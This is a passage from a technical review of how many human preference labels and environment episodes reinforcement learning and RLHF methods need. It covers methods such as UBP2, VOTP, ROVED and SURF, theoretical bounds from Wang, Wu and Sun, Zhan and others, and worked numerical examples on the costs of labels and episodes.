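UBP2 was tested on ten Meta-World tasks with a simulated rater, using a million steps and between 500 and 10,000 labels per task. Its success rate, averaged over the whole of training, was 76.1%, compared with 60.8% and 61.6% for two methods that had no model of the environment. Because of this averaging, both learning early and finishing well raise an agent's score. A version of UBP2 without the uncertainty bonuses or the rule for choosing comparisons averaged 62.6%. The learned model of the environment therefore brought little benefit on its own, and most of the gain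 came from using it to look for informative behaviour.

Results varied widely by task. On opening a drawer, UBP2 averaged 77.7% with 5,000 labels, while the best alternative averaged 43.7%. On hammering, UBP2 averaged 29.9% with 10,000 labels. When the agent learned from camera images, a method without an environment model did better than UBP2 on a running task. UBP2 starts from scratch, but it plans before every step, which takes a lot of computing.

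### Learning how the world works before learning the task

Exploration can also happen long before anyone chooses a task. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) start with a large set of recorded behaviour without rewards and learn as much as possible from it before using any labels.

The approach works because a policy's total reward depends on how long it will spend in each state and how much reward each state gives. Suppose a robot's policy will spend six steps standing and four lying down. If standing earns 1 and lying down earns 0, the total is 6. If the rewards are swapped, the total is 4. The times are the same either way, so the robot can learn them without knowing which reward it will face.

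A technique called the forward-backward representation learns such times for a whole family of policies. It gives each policy a code $z$, usually a list of a few hundred numbers, and each state a list of the same length. Under the method's assumptions, every reward function corresponds to some code, and the policy with that code is the best one for that reward. Learning a task from preferences then comes down to finding $z$:

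$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z \cdot (b_A - b_B)}}.$$

Here $b_A$ and $b_B$ are the averages of the states' lists over the two clips. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with $z \cdot b_A$ as the score of clip A. The labels have to determine only a few hundred numbers, whereas an ordinary reward network may have many thousands. If the states' lists stay fixed, the fitting problem is also convex, so the search cannot get stuck at a minimum that isn't the lowest one. Yang and colleagues then adjusted the lists for the task, which improved results considerably.

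One study tested its method on 16 tasks with four simulated bodies, using 2,000 simulated labels per task and no new environment steps. On four tasks with a four-legged robot, the method averaged 847 out of 1,000, while the best of five earlier offline methods averaged 631. In a separate test on the same robot, cutting the budget from 2,000 labels to 200 lowered performance by only about 10%.

The method failed almost completely on one task, in which a simulated point had to move to the bottom right corner of a space. It scored 6 there, compared with 927 for the top left corner. The recordings contained little movement in that part of the space, and 2,000 labels could not make up for the missing experience. The five earlier methods also did badly on this task. This approach can therefore work with few labels only if the recordings already cover the behaviour people will want, though the same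 recordings can serve many tasks.

### Inferring labels for clips that nobody has judged

An agent can easily produce thousands of pairs of clips that no rater has seen. SURF, a method from 2022, uses the reward model to label some of these pairs. If the model predicts with high confidence which clip a rater would prefer, SURF adds that prediction to the training data as a label. This requires no outside data, but the reward model must already be fairly accurate, or training on its own labels may reinforce its mistakes.

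*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a separate network to infer the labels. The network, trained on a large collection of videos of everyday human activity, turns each clip into a list of numbers so that similar movements get similar lists. The paper's method, VOTP, then matches clips that a rater has judged with unjudged clips using *optimal transport*, which finds the matching with the smallest total distance and can split a clip across several matches.

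In an invented example, a rater has preferred clip W to clip L, and the software needs a label for two new clips, X and Y. Suppose the matching assigns these shares:

| | X | Y |
|---|---:|---:|
| W (preferred) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| L (not preferred) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

X resembles the winner and Y the loser. VOTP multiplies the shares that support X being better (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16) and subtracts the product of those that support Y (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), which leaves 0.15. A perfect match would give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the score is 0.15/0.25 = 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1. With ten judged pairs, VOTP adds up the evidence from all ten. It keeps an inferred label only if the score is far enough from zero. In the simulated tasks, the threshold was between 0.15 and 0.45.

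Luu and colleagues started with 10 labelled pairs and inferred labels for up to 10,000 more on walking and hopping tasks, or up to 50,000 on robot-arm tasks. The policy then learned entirely from recorded behaviour. Their experiments also include policies trained with a reward of zero everywhere, which can do little more than imitate the recordings. The averages over four tasks of each kind are:

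| What the policy learned from | Walking and hopping, score | Robot arm, success |
|---|---:|---:|
| Zero reward | 50.4 | 51.4% |
| 10 labels | 65.3 | 31.0% |
| 10 labels and SURF | 59.5 | 51.0% |
| 10 labels and VOTP | 92.8 | 67.6% |
| Simulated labels for all pairs | 92.4 | 80.1% |
| True reward | 93.6 | 71.0% |

On the walking and hopping tasks, inferred labels worked as well as having simulated labels for every pair. On the arm tasks, VOTP performed almost as well as the true reward but much worse than a full set of labels. Without inferred labels, the same learning method needed roughly 50 to 100 labels to match the true reward on walking and hopping, and about 1,000 on the arm tasks.

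With zero reward, imitating the recordings already achieves 51% success on the arm tasks, so VOTP's ten labels added about 16 percentage points. Using ten labels without VOTP gave worse results than using none, presumably because a reward model trained on so few labels led the policy away from good recorded behaviour.

Luu and colleagues also tested a real robot arm, with a person as the rater. They recorded about 50 remote-controlled attempts at each task, roughly half of them successful. With 5 labels, the robot lifted a banana in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 5 without inferred labels and 2 with imitation. With 10 labels, it opened a drawer in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 5 and 4 respectively. Differences of two or three successes in ten attempts could be luck, but the methods ranked in the same order as in the simulated tasks.

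### Leaving the easy comparisons to a pretrained model

The video network in VOTP can recognize similar movements but has no information about the task. A *vision-language embedding model* can take a description of the task into account. It is trained on images and captions to turn both into lists of numbers, so that the numbers for an image of an open door are close to those for the words "open the door". The similarity between the current camera image and the description can serve as a rough reward. Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, found this reward too inaccurate to train a robot arm by itself. Their method, ROVED, uses it to label the easier comparisons and asks the rater to label the rest.

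The embedding model first labels every pair, choosing the clip whose images better match the description. The software then checks each label against the reward model:

- If the reward model broadly agrees, the label goes into the training data.
- If the reward model gives the label less than about a 0.1% chance of being right, the software reverses it.
- If the case falls between these limits, the pair may go to the rater.

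The rater answers at most a quarter of each batch, or 32 questions every 3,000 steps. Those answers train the reward model and a small added part of the embedding model, which makes the embedding model's later labels more accurate. The added part also learns to predict the robot's action from two successive images. Without this action-prediction training, performance rose at first and then fell as the policy moved on to unfamiliar behaviour.

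Ghosh and colleagues compared ROVED with PEBBLE on eight Meta-World tasks. On most of them, ROVED performed as well as PEBBLE with half as many labels from the simulated rater. It needed about two thirds fewer labels for sweeping an object into a hole and 80% fewer for opening a drawer. SURF did worse than ROVED on every task with the same number of labels. The researchers chose the numbers of labels by finding how many PEBBLE needed for a success rate above 50%, so the reductions could be different for a robot that has to succeed nearly every time.

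An embedding model adapted to opening a door also helped with opening a drawer, and one adapted to closing a window helped with opening it. In the best case, 2,500 labels on the new task were enough to match PEBBLE with 25,000, not counting the labels used for the first task. ROVED needs no recorded behaviour, but it needs camera images, a description of the task in words, and a pretrained model that can connect the two. It may help less with tasks that are hard to describe, which are often the reason for using preference labels.

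The label counts below come from different tasks and standards of success, and a dash marks experiments with no stated total of steps.

| Task | Method | Labels | New steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 2017 method, Christiano and colleagues | 700, human | – | Nearly matched the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 2017 method, Christiano and colleagues | 5,500, human | 50 million | Beat the true reward on Enduro, failed on Q\*bert |
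| Backflip | 2017 method, Christiano and colleagues | 900, human | – | Repeated backflips, judged from video |
| Nine Atari games | Labels and demonstrations, Ibarz and colleagues | 1,100 to 6,800, mostly simulated | 50 million | Demonstrations typically halved human time |
| Walking and running | PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues | 1,400, simulated | – | Matched the true reward |
| Six robot-arm tasks | PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues | 2,500 to 50,000, simulated | – | Matched the true reward |
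| Backflip | PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues | 50, human | – | A backflip, judged from video |
| Ten robot-arm tasks | Learned environment model, *UBP2* | 500 to 10,000, simulated | 1 million | 76.1% success, averaged over training |
| Four tasks with a four-legged robot | Reward-free representation, Yang and colleagues | 2,000, simulated | None | 847 out of 1,000 |
| Four simulated robot-arm tasks | VOTP, Luu and colleagues | 10, simulated | None | 67.6% success, 71.0% with the true reward |
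| Lifting a banana, real robot | VOTP, Luu and colleagues | 5, human | None | 8 of 10 attempts |
| Eight robot-arm tasks | ROVED, Ghosh and colleagues | 50% to 80% fewer than PEBBLE, simulated | – | Matched or beat PEBBLE |

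## What sets the number of labels, and what sets the number of episodes?

In theory, the number of labels depends on how hard the reward is to learn, and the number of episodes on how hard the environment is to learn. A robot may need thousands of attempts to learn to walk, even with a perfect description of walking, while its raters only have to convey what counts as walking. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) proved in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that an agent learning from comparisons can learn in as many episodes as one that sees the true reward, using a number of labels that need not grow with the number of episodes. The result depends on several assumptions, and the number of labels can become enormous when those assumptions only just hold.

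### An interface that asks only when it has to

Wang and colleagues put a program between the raters and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The algorithm runs an episode, submits its *trajectory* (the record of states and actions) and receives a reward, just as it would in a game with a score. The program, which they call a preference-to-reward interface, starts with a set of candidate reward functions and a reference trajectory from a random policy. It handles each new trajectory as follows:

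1. It works out how much better or worse the new trajectory is than the reference one under every candidate still in the set.
2. If all the candidates give nearly the same answer, it returns that answer as the reward, and nobody has to label anything.
3. If the answers differ by more than a set tolerance, raters compare the new trajectory with the reference one many times.
4. The program converts the share of choices for the new trajectory into a reward, returns it, and drops the candidates that fit the labels so far too poorly.

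Suppose a delivery robot earns an unknown number of points for each parcel and loses an unknown number for each collision. Its reference trajectory contains no parcels or collisions. If earlier labels have established the value of a parcel, the program can score a run with three parcels and no collisions by itself, but it sends the first run with a collision to the raters. Once they have judged it, the program can score any mixture of parcels and collisions, so thousands of further episodes need no labels.

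Asking people to label every episode would bring back the problems of having them score the agent directly. Learning the whole reward before training would require someone to collect sufficiently varied behaviour first, which can be as hard as the original problem. Learning the reward during training avoids this step because the reinforcement learning algorithm explores anyway.

### The theorem

With probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, the agent learns a policy whose expected total reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, using

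$$\text{episodes} = C(\varepsilon, \delta), \qquad \text{labels} = \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2\, g(\varepsilon)^2}\right).$$

- $C(\varepsilon, \delta)$ is the number of episodes that the underlying algorithm needs when it sees the true reward.
- $g(\varepsilon)$ is the error in each reward that this algorithm can tolerate and still reach the same standard.
- $d$ is the *eluder dimension* of the candidate rewards, which measures how many different trajectories people may have to judge.
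- $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the *link function*, the curve that turns a difference in reward into the probability of a choice.
- $\tilde{O}$ means that the formula leaves out constant factors and logarithms.

Doubling $d$ or halving the tolerance multiplies the bound on labels by four. One factor of $d$ comes from the number of trajectories that people judge, and the other from the number of times they judge each one. People have to judge each trajectory more times as $d$ grows because small errors on more trajectories add up, so each reward has to be more accurate.

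The eluder dimension is the length of the longest list of trajectories in which every entry can still be a surprise. Formally, for some $\varepsilon'$ at least as large as the chosen accuracy, each trajectory $x_i$ must have two candidate rewards $f$ and $h$ that nearly agree on everything earlier in the list and differ on $x_i$:

$$\sqrt{\sum_{j<i} \big(f(x_j) - h(x_j)\big)^2} \le \varepsilon' \quad \text{and} \quad |f(x_i) - h(x_i)| \ge \varepsilon'.$$

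The delivery robot's reward has two unknown numbers. Given the exact values of a run with three parcels and a run with two parcels and a collision, the program can calculate the value of every other run, so the list of surprises ends after two entries. A reward that adds up 50 known features with unknown weights would allow about 50 surprises. Inexact answers add a logarithmic factor, and the unknown zero point of the scale adds one more dimension. At the other extreme, if every combination of state and action has its own unrelated reward, each combination can be a surprise.

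### What the theorem assumes

The set of candidates must contain the true reward. The program must also know the link function, whose slope must be at least $\alpha$ over the whole range of possible rewards. Wang and colleagues show why knowing the curve matters. Suppose raters prefer outcome A to B 70% of the time, B to C 80% of the time, and A to C 90.3% of the time. The logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model explains these choices with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A different curve explains them equally well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Now let one action lead to B for certain and another lead to A with probability 0.61 and to C otherwise. The gamble is worth about −0.02 on the logistic scale and +0.005 on the other, so the two scales recommend different actions. More labels on these three outcomes would not settle the matter. (The paper prints the two probabilities the other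 way round, but with those numbers both scales favour B.)

The proof also treats repeated comparisons of the same pair as independent. A person shown the same two videos again will probably give the same answer, so the repeats would have to come from different people who share one scale of reward. Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their extension to rankings of many items, since one evaluator seems unlikely to rank several copies of the same two items independently. They also note that human preferences can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, and no score can fit such preferences. For these cases they look for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons with any other policy.

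Finally, the underlying algorithm has to tolerate small errors in the reward, and this condition weakens the separation between the two budgets. Wang and colleagues show how to make any algorithm tolerate errors of about $1/C$. If that is all it can tolerate, $g$ equals $1/C$ and the bound on labels grows with the square of the number of episodes. Many algorithms tolerate much larger errors. For one that learns a table of $S$ states and $A$ actions over episodes of $H$ steps, the bounds are

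$$\text{episodes} = \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{H^3 S A}{\varepsilon^2}\right), \qquad \text{labels} = \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{H^2 S^2 A^2}{\alpha^2 \varepsilon^2}\right).$$

The number of labels no longer depends on how many episodes the algorithm runs, but labels can still outnumber episodes. The ratio of the label bound to the episode bound is $SA/(\alpha^2 H)$, so with 1,000 state-action pairs and 10 steps per episode, the label bound is at least 100 times the episode bound. The label bound is small only when the reward is much simpler than the environment, as when a few features describe success in a complicated world.

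Building the comparisons into a particular algorithm can reduce the number of labels needed. Wang and colleagues did this for a method that learns a model of the environment. Their bound on labels grows with $d$ times the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards, instead of with $d^3$, but it also includes a term for the difficulty of learning the environment.

### Why near-certain choices carry little information

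The slope $\alpha$ can matter more than everything else in the formula. For the logistic curve, the slope at a reward difference of $x$ is

$$\sigma'(x) = \frac{1}{2 + e^{x} + e^{-x}}.$$

The slope is steepest when two options are equally good and falls off quickly as one pulls ahead:

| Reward difference | Chance of choosing the better option | Choices of the worse option per 1,000 | 1/slope | (1/slope)² |
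|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50% | 500 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 73% | 269 | 5.1 | 26 |
| 3 | 95% | 47 | 22 | 490 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 6.7 | 150 | 22,600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.05 | 22,000 | 485 million |

It is far easier to tell whether two responses differ by 0 points or 1 than whether they differ by 5 or 6. Going from a difference of 0 to 1 changes the expected vote for the better response from 50 out of 100 to 73. Raters would choose the worse response 6.7 times in 1,000 with a difference of 5, and 2.5 times in 1,000 with a difference of 6. If 100 raters made the comparison, they would be unanimous about half the time with a difference of 5 and more than three quarters of the time with a difference of 6, so the result would be weak evidence for either.

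The theorem's bound on labels has $\alpha^2$ in the denominator, so it rises almost 900-fold when the range of rewards grows from 1 to 5. Raters who never made mistakes would be even less help. If everyone prefers A to B and B to C, the labels give the order of the three outcomes but don't show whether B is closer in reward to A or to C. An agent choosing between a certain B and an even chance of A or C could not tell which is better, however many labels it had.

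The interface makes this problem worse because it compares all behaviour with a single trajectory from a random policy. As the agent improves, it beats this reference almost every time, so the labels give less information about which good behaviour is best.

### Removing the exponential cost

For language models, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, found that every proven bound for earlier online methods grew exponentially with the range of rewards, $R_{\max}$. Earlier researchers had suspected that this was unavoidable. The range can easily be large, for instance when a question has one correct answer and raters nearly always recognise it.

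SE-POPO trains the policy in stages. In each stage, the policy writes one response to a prompt, a fixed opponent writes another, and a rater chooses between them. The first opponent is the original model, and each later opponent is the policy produced by the previous stage. SE-POPO also explores differently, favouring policies that might win often against the current opponent, whereas earlier methods favoured policies that might earn a high reward.

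Against a weak opponent, the policy soon wins most comparisons, and further labels can't show how much better it could be. But winning clearly more than half the time already requires a reward some fixed amount above the opponent's. Each stage therefore gains at least that much, and a number of stages proportional to $R_{\max}$ closes the whole gap. Once the policy is no more than a point ahead of its opponent, comparisons are informative again. Chen and colleagues prove that the remaining loss in reward is then at most $20R_{\max}$ times the remaining loss in win rate. The total number of labels is

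$$\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{d\, R_{\max}^{7} \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $d$ is the number of features in a linear model of the raters' choices.

The result requires raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model, a candidate set that contains the true reward, and about $R_{\max}$ stages. The penalty that keeps the policy close to the original model must be small, and the best policy must not be too far from that model. The main proof assumes that choice probabilities are linear in known features, but an appendix extends it to more general models.

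A seventh power still grows quickly. At a range of 5, $R_{\max}^7$ is about 78,000, while $e^{2R_{\max}}$, which is roughly the square of 1/slope, is about 22,000. The seventh power becomes smaller than the exponential at a range of about 6.6, where raters choose the better response more than 99.8% of the time. Constants would shift this point, but the improvement matters most when preferences are extremely lopsided.

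Chen and colleagues tested a simplified version of SE-POPO on a language model with 8 billion parameters, using a reward model as the simulated rater. After three rounds of training, SE-POPO won 73.3% of comparisons on new prompts from the training distribution, compared with 72.4% for ordinary online training and 73.0% for an earlier method with active exploration. Part of the small gain might come from length, since SE-POPO also wrote slightly longer responses. In a separate experiment with the ordinary method, they changed only the source of one response in each training pair. When both responses came from the current policy, the policy's win rate against the original model rose from 87.0% to 91.2% between the second and third rounds. When one response came from the original model, it rose from 86.8% to 89.4%. This fits the theory, though the difference is modest.

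Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, direct comparisons towards the reward differences that matter most for improving the policy. In a simplified setting without sequences of actions, their algorithm's regret over $T$ rounds is polynomial in all the quantities that describe the problem and grows as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, where $\beta$ is a parameter of the algorithm. With $\beta = 1$, halving the average regret per round would take eight times as many rounds.

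### How quickly more labels reduce the error

A more complex reward takes more labels to learn. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, and a program estimates the weights from $n$ labels. The mean squared error of its predicted reward differences is proportional to $d/n$, and no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. A reward with twice as many features therefore needs twice as many labels for the same error. Halving the typical error, which is the square root of the mean squared error, takes four times as many labels.

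Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, ask what happens if most features don't matter. Someone choosing a phone may care about the price, the camera and little else. If only $k$ of the $d$ weights differ from zero, the best possible rate improves to

$$\frac{k \log(d/k)}{n}.$$

With 2,048 features of which 92 matter, $k\log(d/k)$ is about 285. The logarithm appears because we don't know in advance which features matter. If the constants were the same in both formulas, this reward would need about a seventh as many labels as one that depends on all 2,048 features.

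Reaching this rate exactly requires trying every possible subset of features, which is infeasible. A practical method instead adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes unhelpful weights to zero. Yao and colleagues prove that this method comes close to that rate if the features are not too strongly related, and that its error falls more slowly otherwise.

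Yao and colleagues tested the penalty on human preference data with two language models of 70 million and 1 billion parameters. When they trained the whole network, the penalty raised the reward model's accuracy by 0.9%. When they trained only the last layer of the larger network, a setup much closer to the theory, accuracy rose by at least 3%. That layer used about 4.5% of its 2,048 features with 800 labels and about 7.5% with 3,200. Because the number of features used grew with the data, these percentages probably reflect what the labels could support as much as how many features people care about. The proofs and experiments cover only the reward model's accuracy, and no policies were trained with it.

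The penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point can also reduce how quickly the data requirement grows as the allowed loss, $\varepsilon$, shrinks. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) describes results for policies that maximise reward minus such a penalty. With suitable recorded data, the number of samples needed grows as $1/\varepsilon$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ in ordinary reinforcement learning, so halving the allowed loss takes about twice the data instead of four times as much. This is because the penalised optimum moves smoothly as the reward changes, so a small error in the reward causes a loss proportional to the square of that error. The benefit applies to the penalised goal, which may differ from what raters want if the penalty is large.

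### Why labels can be a small share of the total

Christiano and colleagues found in 2017 that people needed to judge less than 1% of an agent's behaviour. *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation. In each phase of its algorithm, raters compare the agent's past behaviour with that of a baseline policy, and the program fits a reward to all the comparisons from that phase. It then improves the policy $T$ times against this fixed reward, each time running new episodes but collecting no new labels. Each policy evaluation needs about as many episodes as the reward estimate needs labels, so labels make up roughly $1/T$ of the total data.

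Du and colleagues checked this in a small artificial environment with 22 states and 5 actions. The agent has to choose the right action five times in a row to open a lock with a large prize, while wrong actions earn tiny immediate rewards that tempt it away. The algorithm ran 30 phases with 2,500 comparisons each. The formula in the paper gives these totals:

| Policy improvements per phase, $T$ | Labels | Episodes | Labels as a share of episodes |
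|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 75,000 | 7.7 million | 0.97% |
| 100 | 75,000 | 15.2 million | 0.49% |
| 200 | 75,000 | 30.2 million | 0.25% |

The agent did about as well as one that saw the true reward. But the share of labels fell only because the agent ran more episodes. 75,000 labels is also a lot for an environment with 110 state-action pairs. At the 2017 rate of about 1,000 labels an hour, a person would need 75 hours to give them. Du and colleagues' result therefore explains the ratio of labels to episodes better than it explains the number of either.

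The bound is also loose. *On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization* (Gaur, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) calculates that the total number of samples in Du and colleagues' analysis grows as $1/\varepsilon^{18}$. Halving the allowed error $\varepsilon$ would multiply the samples by about 262,000, which the paper calls impractical.

### What the bounds cannot predict about neural networks

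Most of these results assume a reward built from known features, whereas a neural network learns its own features. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* partly closes this gap. A *kernel* is a formula for how similar two situations are, and kernel methods predict the reward in a new situation from the rewards in similar ones, so they can represent curved and irregular reward functions. The paper's algorithm runs two policies in each round, and its average regret shrinks towards zero over more rounds, so one label per round is eventually enough to learn both the reward and the environment.

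"Eventually" can be a very long time. The regret after $K$ rounds grows at most as

$$K^{\,1 - \frac{(b-1)^2}{2b(b+1)}}, \qquad b = 1 + \frac{2\nu}{m},$$

where $\nu$ measures the smoothness of the kernel and $m$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state and an action. With $\nu = 2.5$ and one dimension, halving the average regret takes about 10 times as many rounds. With ten dimensions, it takes about a billion times as many. The bound is also proportional to the largest value of 1/slope, so it too becomes exponentially worse as the range of total rewards grows. Whether a better algorithm could have much lower regret is an open question.

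Very wide neural networks behave much like kernel methods during training, so theorists find kernels a useful stand-in. Results for networks themselves need further assumptions. Gaur and colleagues prove that an algorithm with neural networks needs a number of samples that grows as $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$, so halving the error takes about 11 times as many. They assume, roughly, that training cannot get stuck while the loss is still far from its minimum. Du and colleagues also analyse two-layer networks. One of their error terms shrinks with the sixteenth root of the network's width, so halving it requires 65,536 times the width. Other terms grow with the width, and the paper's counterpart of $\alpha$ shrinks exponentially with the square root of the width. Taken literally, the bound would make a wide reward network impractical to train.

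Real networks do much better than this guarantee suggests. The reward networks in robot experiments often have many thousands of weights, yet agents have learned to walk from 700 labels. If $d$ were the number of weights, $d/n$ would be well above 1 and the guarantee would be useless. The effective $d$ must be much smaller, presumably because the network's structure and training tend to produce simple rewards and because the agent visits only a small part of the possible states. Nobody can work out this number from the network in advance. The method of Yang and colleagues is a partial exception because it fixes the number at a few hundred before any labelling, which is consistent with its success with few labels.

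Even when $d$ is known, the bounds overstate the labels a typical problem needs, because they cover the worst case. Suppose the true reward difference between two trajectories is 1, rewards have a range of 1, and a program has to estimate the difference to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. Following the steps in Wang and colleagues' proof gives about 38,000 repeated comparisons, while a standard normal approximation gives about 2,000.

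The interface would be hard to build with neural networks, because no program can keep track of every network that fits the labels. Practical methods such as UBP2 rely on disagreement among a few networks instead. If they all make the same mistake, the agent receives a wrong reward and the raters never see the trajectory.

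## Can extra episodes replace labels, or extra labels replace episodes?

Labels and episodes can replace each other, but only up to a point. If an agent has few labels, its learned reward is partly wrong, and beyond some number of episodes it only gets better at pursuing that reward. More labels make the learned reward more accurate, but the agent still needs episodes to learn how to achieve it. Between these extremes, theory gives a rough estimate of how many episodes can replace a label, and the cheapest combination depends on the prices of each.

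### Asking only when the answer is in doubt

An agent can save labels by skipping comparisons whose results it can predict. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, analyse an algorithm that works this way. In each round, the agent runs one episode with its newest policy and one with the policy from the round before. (Two episodes from the same policy can look almost identical, which leaves a rater little to compare.) The algorithm then decides whether to show the pair to a rater:

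1. It fits a reward function to all the labels so far.
2. It draws many pairs of reward functions at random from a cloud around this estimate. The cloud is widest where the labels have given the least information.
3. For each pair of functions, it calculates how much they disagree about the difference in reward between the two episodes.
4. It asks for a label if the average disagreement is above a threshold $\varepsilon$, and otherwise moves on.

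If one function puts the newer episode 4 points ahead and the other puts it 1 point ahead, they disagree by 3 points. Drawing a sample is much easier than tracking every candidate reward, which the interface of Wang and colleagues requires.

A higher threshold saves labels and raises regret. For an environment and a reward that are linear in $d$ known features, with $T$ rounds and episodes of $H$ steps, Wu and Sun prove that

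$$\text{regret} = \tilde O\!\left(\varepsilon T\sqrt{d} + d^3 H^{5/2}\gamma\sqrt{T} + d^{17/2}H^{11/2}\gamma^3\right), \qquad \text{labels} = \tilde O\!\left(\frac{d^4\gamma^4}{\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

Here $\gamma$ measures how hard it is to infer rewards from choices, and it grows with the largest value of 1/slope. The first term of the regret comes from the questions that the agent skips, and it adds to the regret in every round. The second comes from learning by trial and error, and its average per round shrinks as training goes on. The third doesn't grow with the number of rounds.

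Suppose the agent trains for 10,000 rounds, and ignore every factor except $T$. Setting $\varepsilon = T^{-\beta}$ simplifies the bounds to a regret of $T^{1-\beta}$ and $T^{2\beta}$ labels:

| $\beta$ | Threshold | Labels | Total regret | Average regret per round |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 3/8 | 0.032 | 1,000 | 316 | 0.032 |
| 1/2 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 |

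Cutting the average regret by a factor of ten takes a hundred times as many labels, and extra rounds can't replace them. With only 100 labels for a million rounds, the threshold would have to stay at 0.1, and so would the average regret. Wu and Sun cite an earlier proof that no algorithm can improve how the trade-off between regret and labels depends on $T$ in the worst case.

The actual bounds are much larger than the numbers in the table. With ten features, the $d^4$ factor alone multiplies the number of labels by 10,000, though Wu and Sun say the dependence on $d$ and $H$ may be loose. They prove a similar trade-off for more general rewards and environments, but that guarantee covers average performance over problems drawn from a known distribution.

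### Exploring before anyone gives a label

A developer can also run all the training episodes before collecting any labels. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) proposes an algorithm that first explores without any reward and learns a model of the environment. It uses this model to choose pairs of policies whose behaviour differs in ways that earlier pairs have not covered, and runs them. Raters then label all the resulting pairs of episodes in one batch, and the algorithm fits a reward function to the labels and works out the best policy for it.

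In an environment with $S$ states and $A$ actions, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes

$$\text{episode pairs} = \tilde O\!\left(\frac{S^2 A d + \kappa^2 d^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right), \qquad \text{labels} = \tilde O\!\left(\frac{\kappa^2 d^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

where $\kappa$ is the largest value of 1/slope, and the formulas leave out the length of an episode and the size of the features and their weights. With 100 states, 10 actions, 10 features and a reward range of 1, $\kappa^2$ is about 26. The first formula then gives about a million pairs, divided by $\varepsilon^2$, and the second gives 2,600 labels, also divided by $\varepsilon^2$. An earlier algorithm with the same bound on episode pairs asked for a label on every one, which would be nearly 400 times as many labels.

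Wang and colleagues object to learning the whole reward first because the exploration it requires can be at least as hard as the task itself. The bounds in this example support their objection. If raters can compare single steps, the interface needs about as many labels as exploring first, again ignoring episode length, but its bound on episodes is proportional to $SA$, or 1,000. By these bounds, exploring first would use about a thousand times as many episodes. These are upper bounds for two different algorithms, so the real gap could be much smaller.

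Exploring first has two advantages that these totals leave out. Raters can all work at the same time, without waiting for the agent. The same episodes can also be used to learn many different rewards, if they all depend on the same features. In the example, this reuse would make up for the extra exploration after about a thousand tasks. PEBBLE also explores first, but for far fewer episodes, and it keeps collecting labels as the policy improves.

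Zhan and colleagues also consider asking raters to compare two actions in the same situation by how well the best policy could do after each. The penalty for lopsided choices, $\kappa^2$, then grows exponentially with the most a single action can lose, rather than with the total reward of an episode. If an episode can earn 10 points but no single action can lose more than 1, $\kappa^2$ falls from 485 million to 26. The raters have to judge consequences that have not happened yet, as a chess coach does when comparing two moves.

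P-OMLE, an algorithm from Wang and colleagues' paper, learns the environment and the reward together. In each round, it takes all the combinations of environment model and reward function that fit the data, and follows the policy that does best under the most favourable one. A rater compares the result with one fixed early episode. If the policy does worse than predicted, the new data count against the environment model, the reward function or both. Because the agent explores behaviour that might be good, it uses fewer episodes on behaviour that nobody could want. But P-OMLE requires a label in every round, even when the agent is uncertain only about how the environment works.

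| Design | When raters give labels | Where the cost falls |
|---|---|---|
| Query threshold, Wu and Sun | During training, when sampled rewards disagree | Regret, if the threshold is high |
| Explore first, Zhan and colleagues | In one batch, after exploration | Episodes |
| P-OMLE, Wang and colleagues | In every round | Labels, if the environment is hard to learn |

### The cheapest combination

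If a label costs $p_L$ and an episode costs $p_E$, then $L$ labels and $E$ episodes cost

$$C = p_L L + p_E E.$$

A developer wants the lowest cost among all the combinations that produce an equally good policy. Wu and Sun's bounds suggest the shape of this curve. Solving the second bound for $\varepsilon$, putting the result into the first and dividing by the number of rounds gives an average regret of roughly

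$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{L}} + \frac{b}{\sqrt{E}},$$

where $a$ reflects the difficulty of the reward and $b$ mainly that of the environment. (The third term of the regret shrinks fastest, so this leaves it out.) At the cheapest point on the curve, an extra dollar brings the same improvement whether it buys labels or episodes. That happens when

$$\frac{E}{L} = \left(\frac{b\,p_L}{a\,p_E}\right)^{2/3}.$$

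If labels become eight times as expensive relative to episodes, the best ratio of episodes to labels rises only fourfold.

In the invented example below, $a$ and $b$ are both 1 and every row has an average regret of 0.1. A label costs $1, and an episode costs $0.001 in a simulator or $100 on a physical robot.

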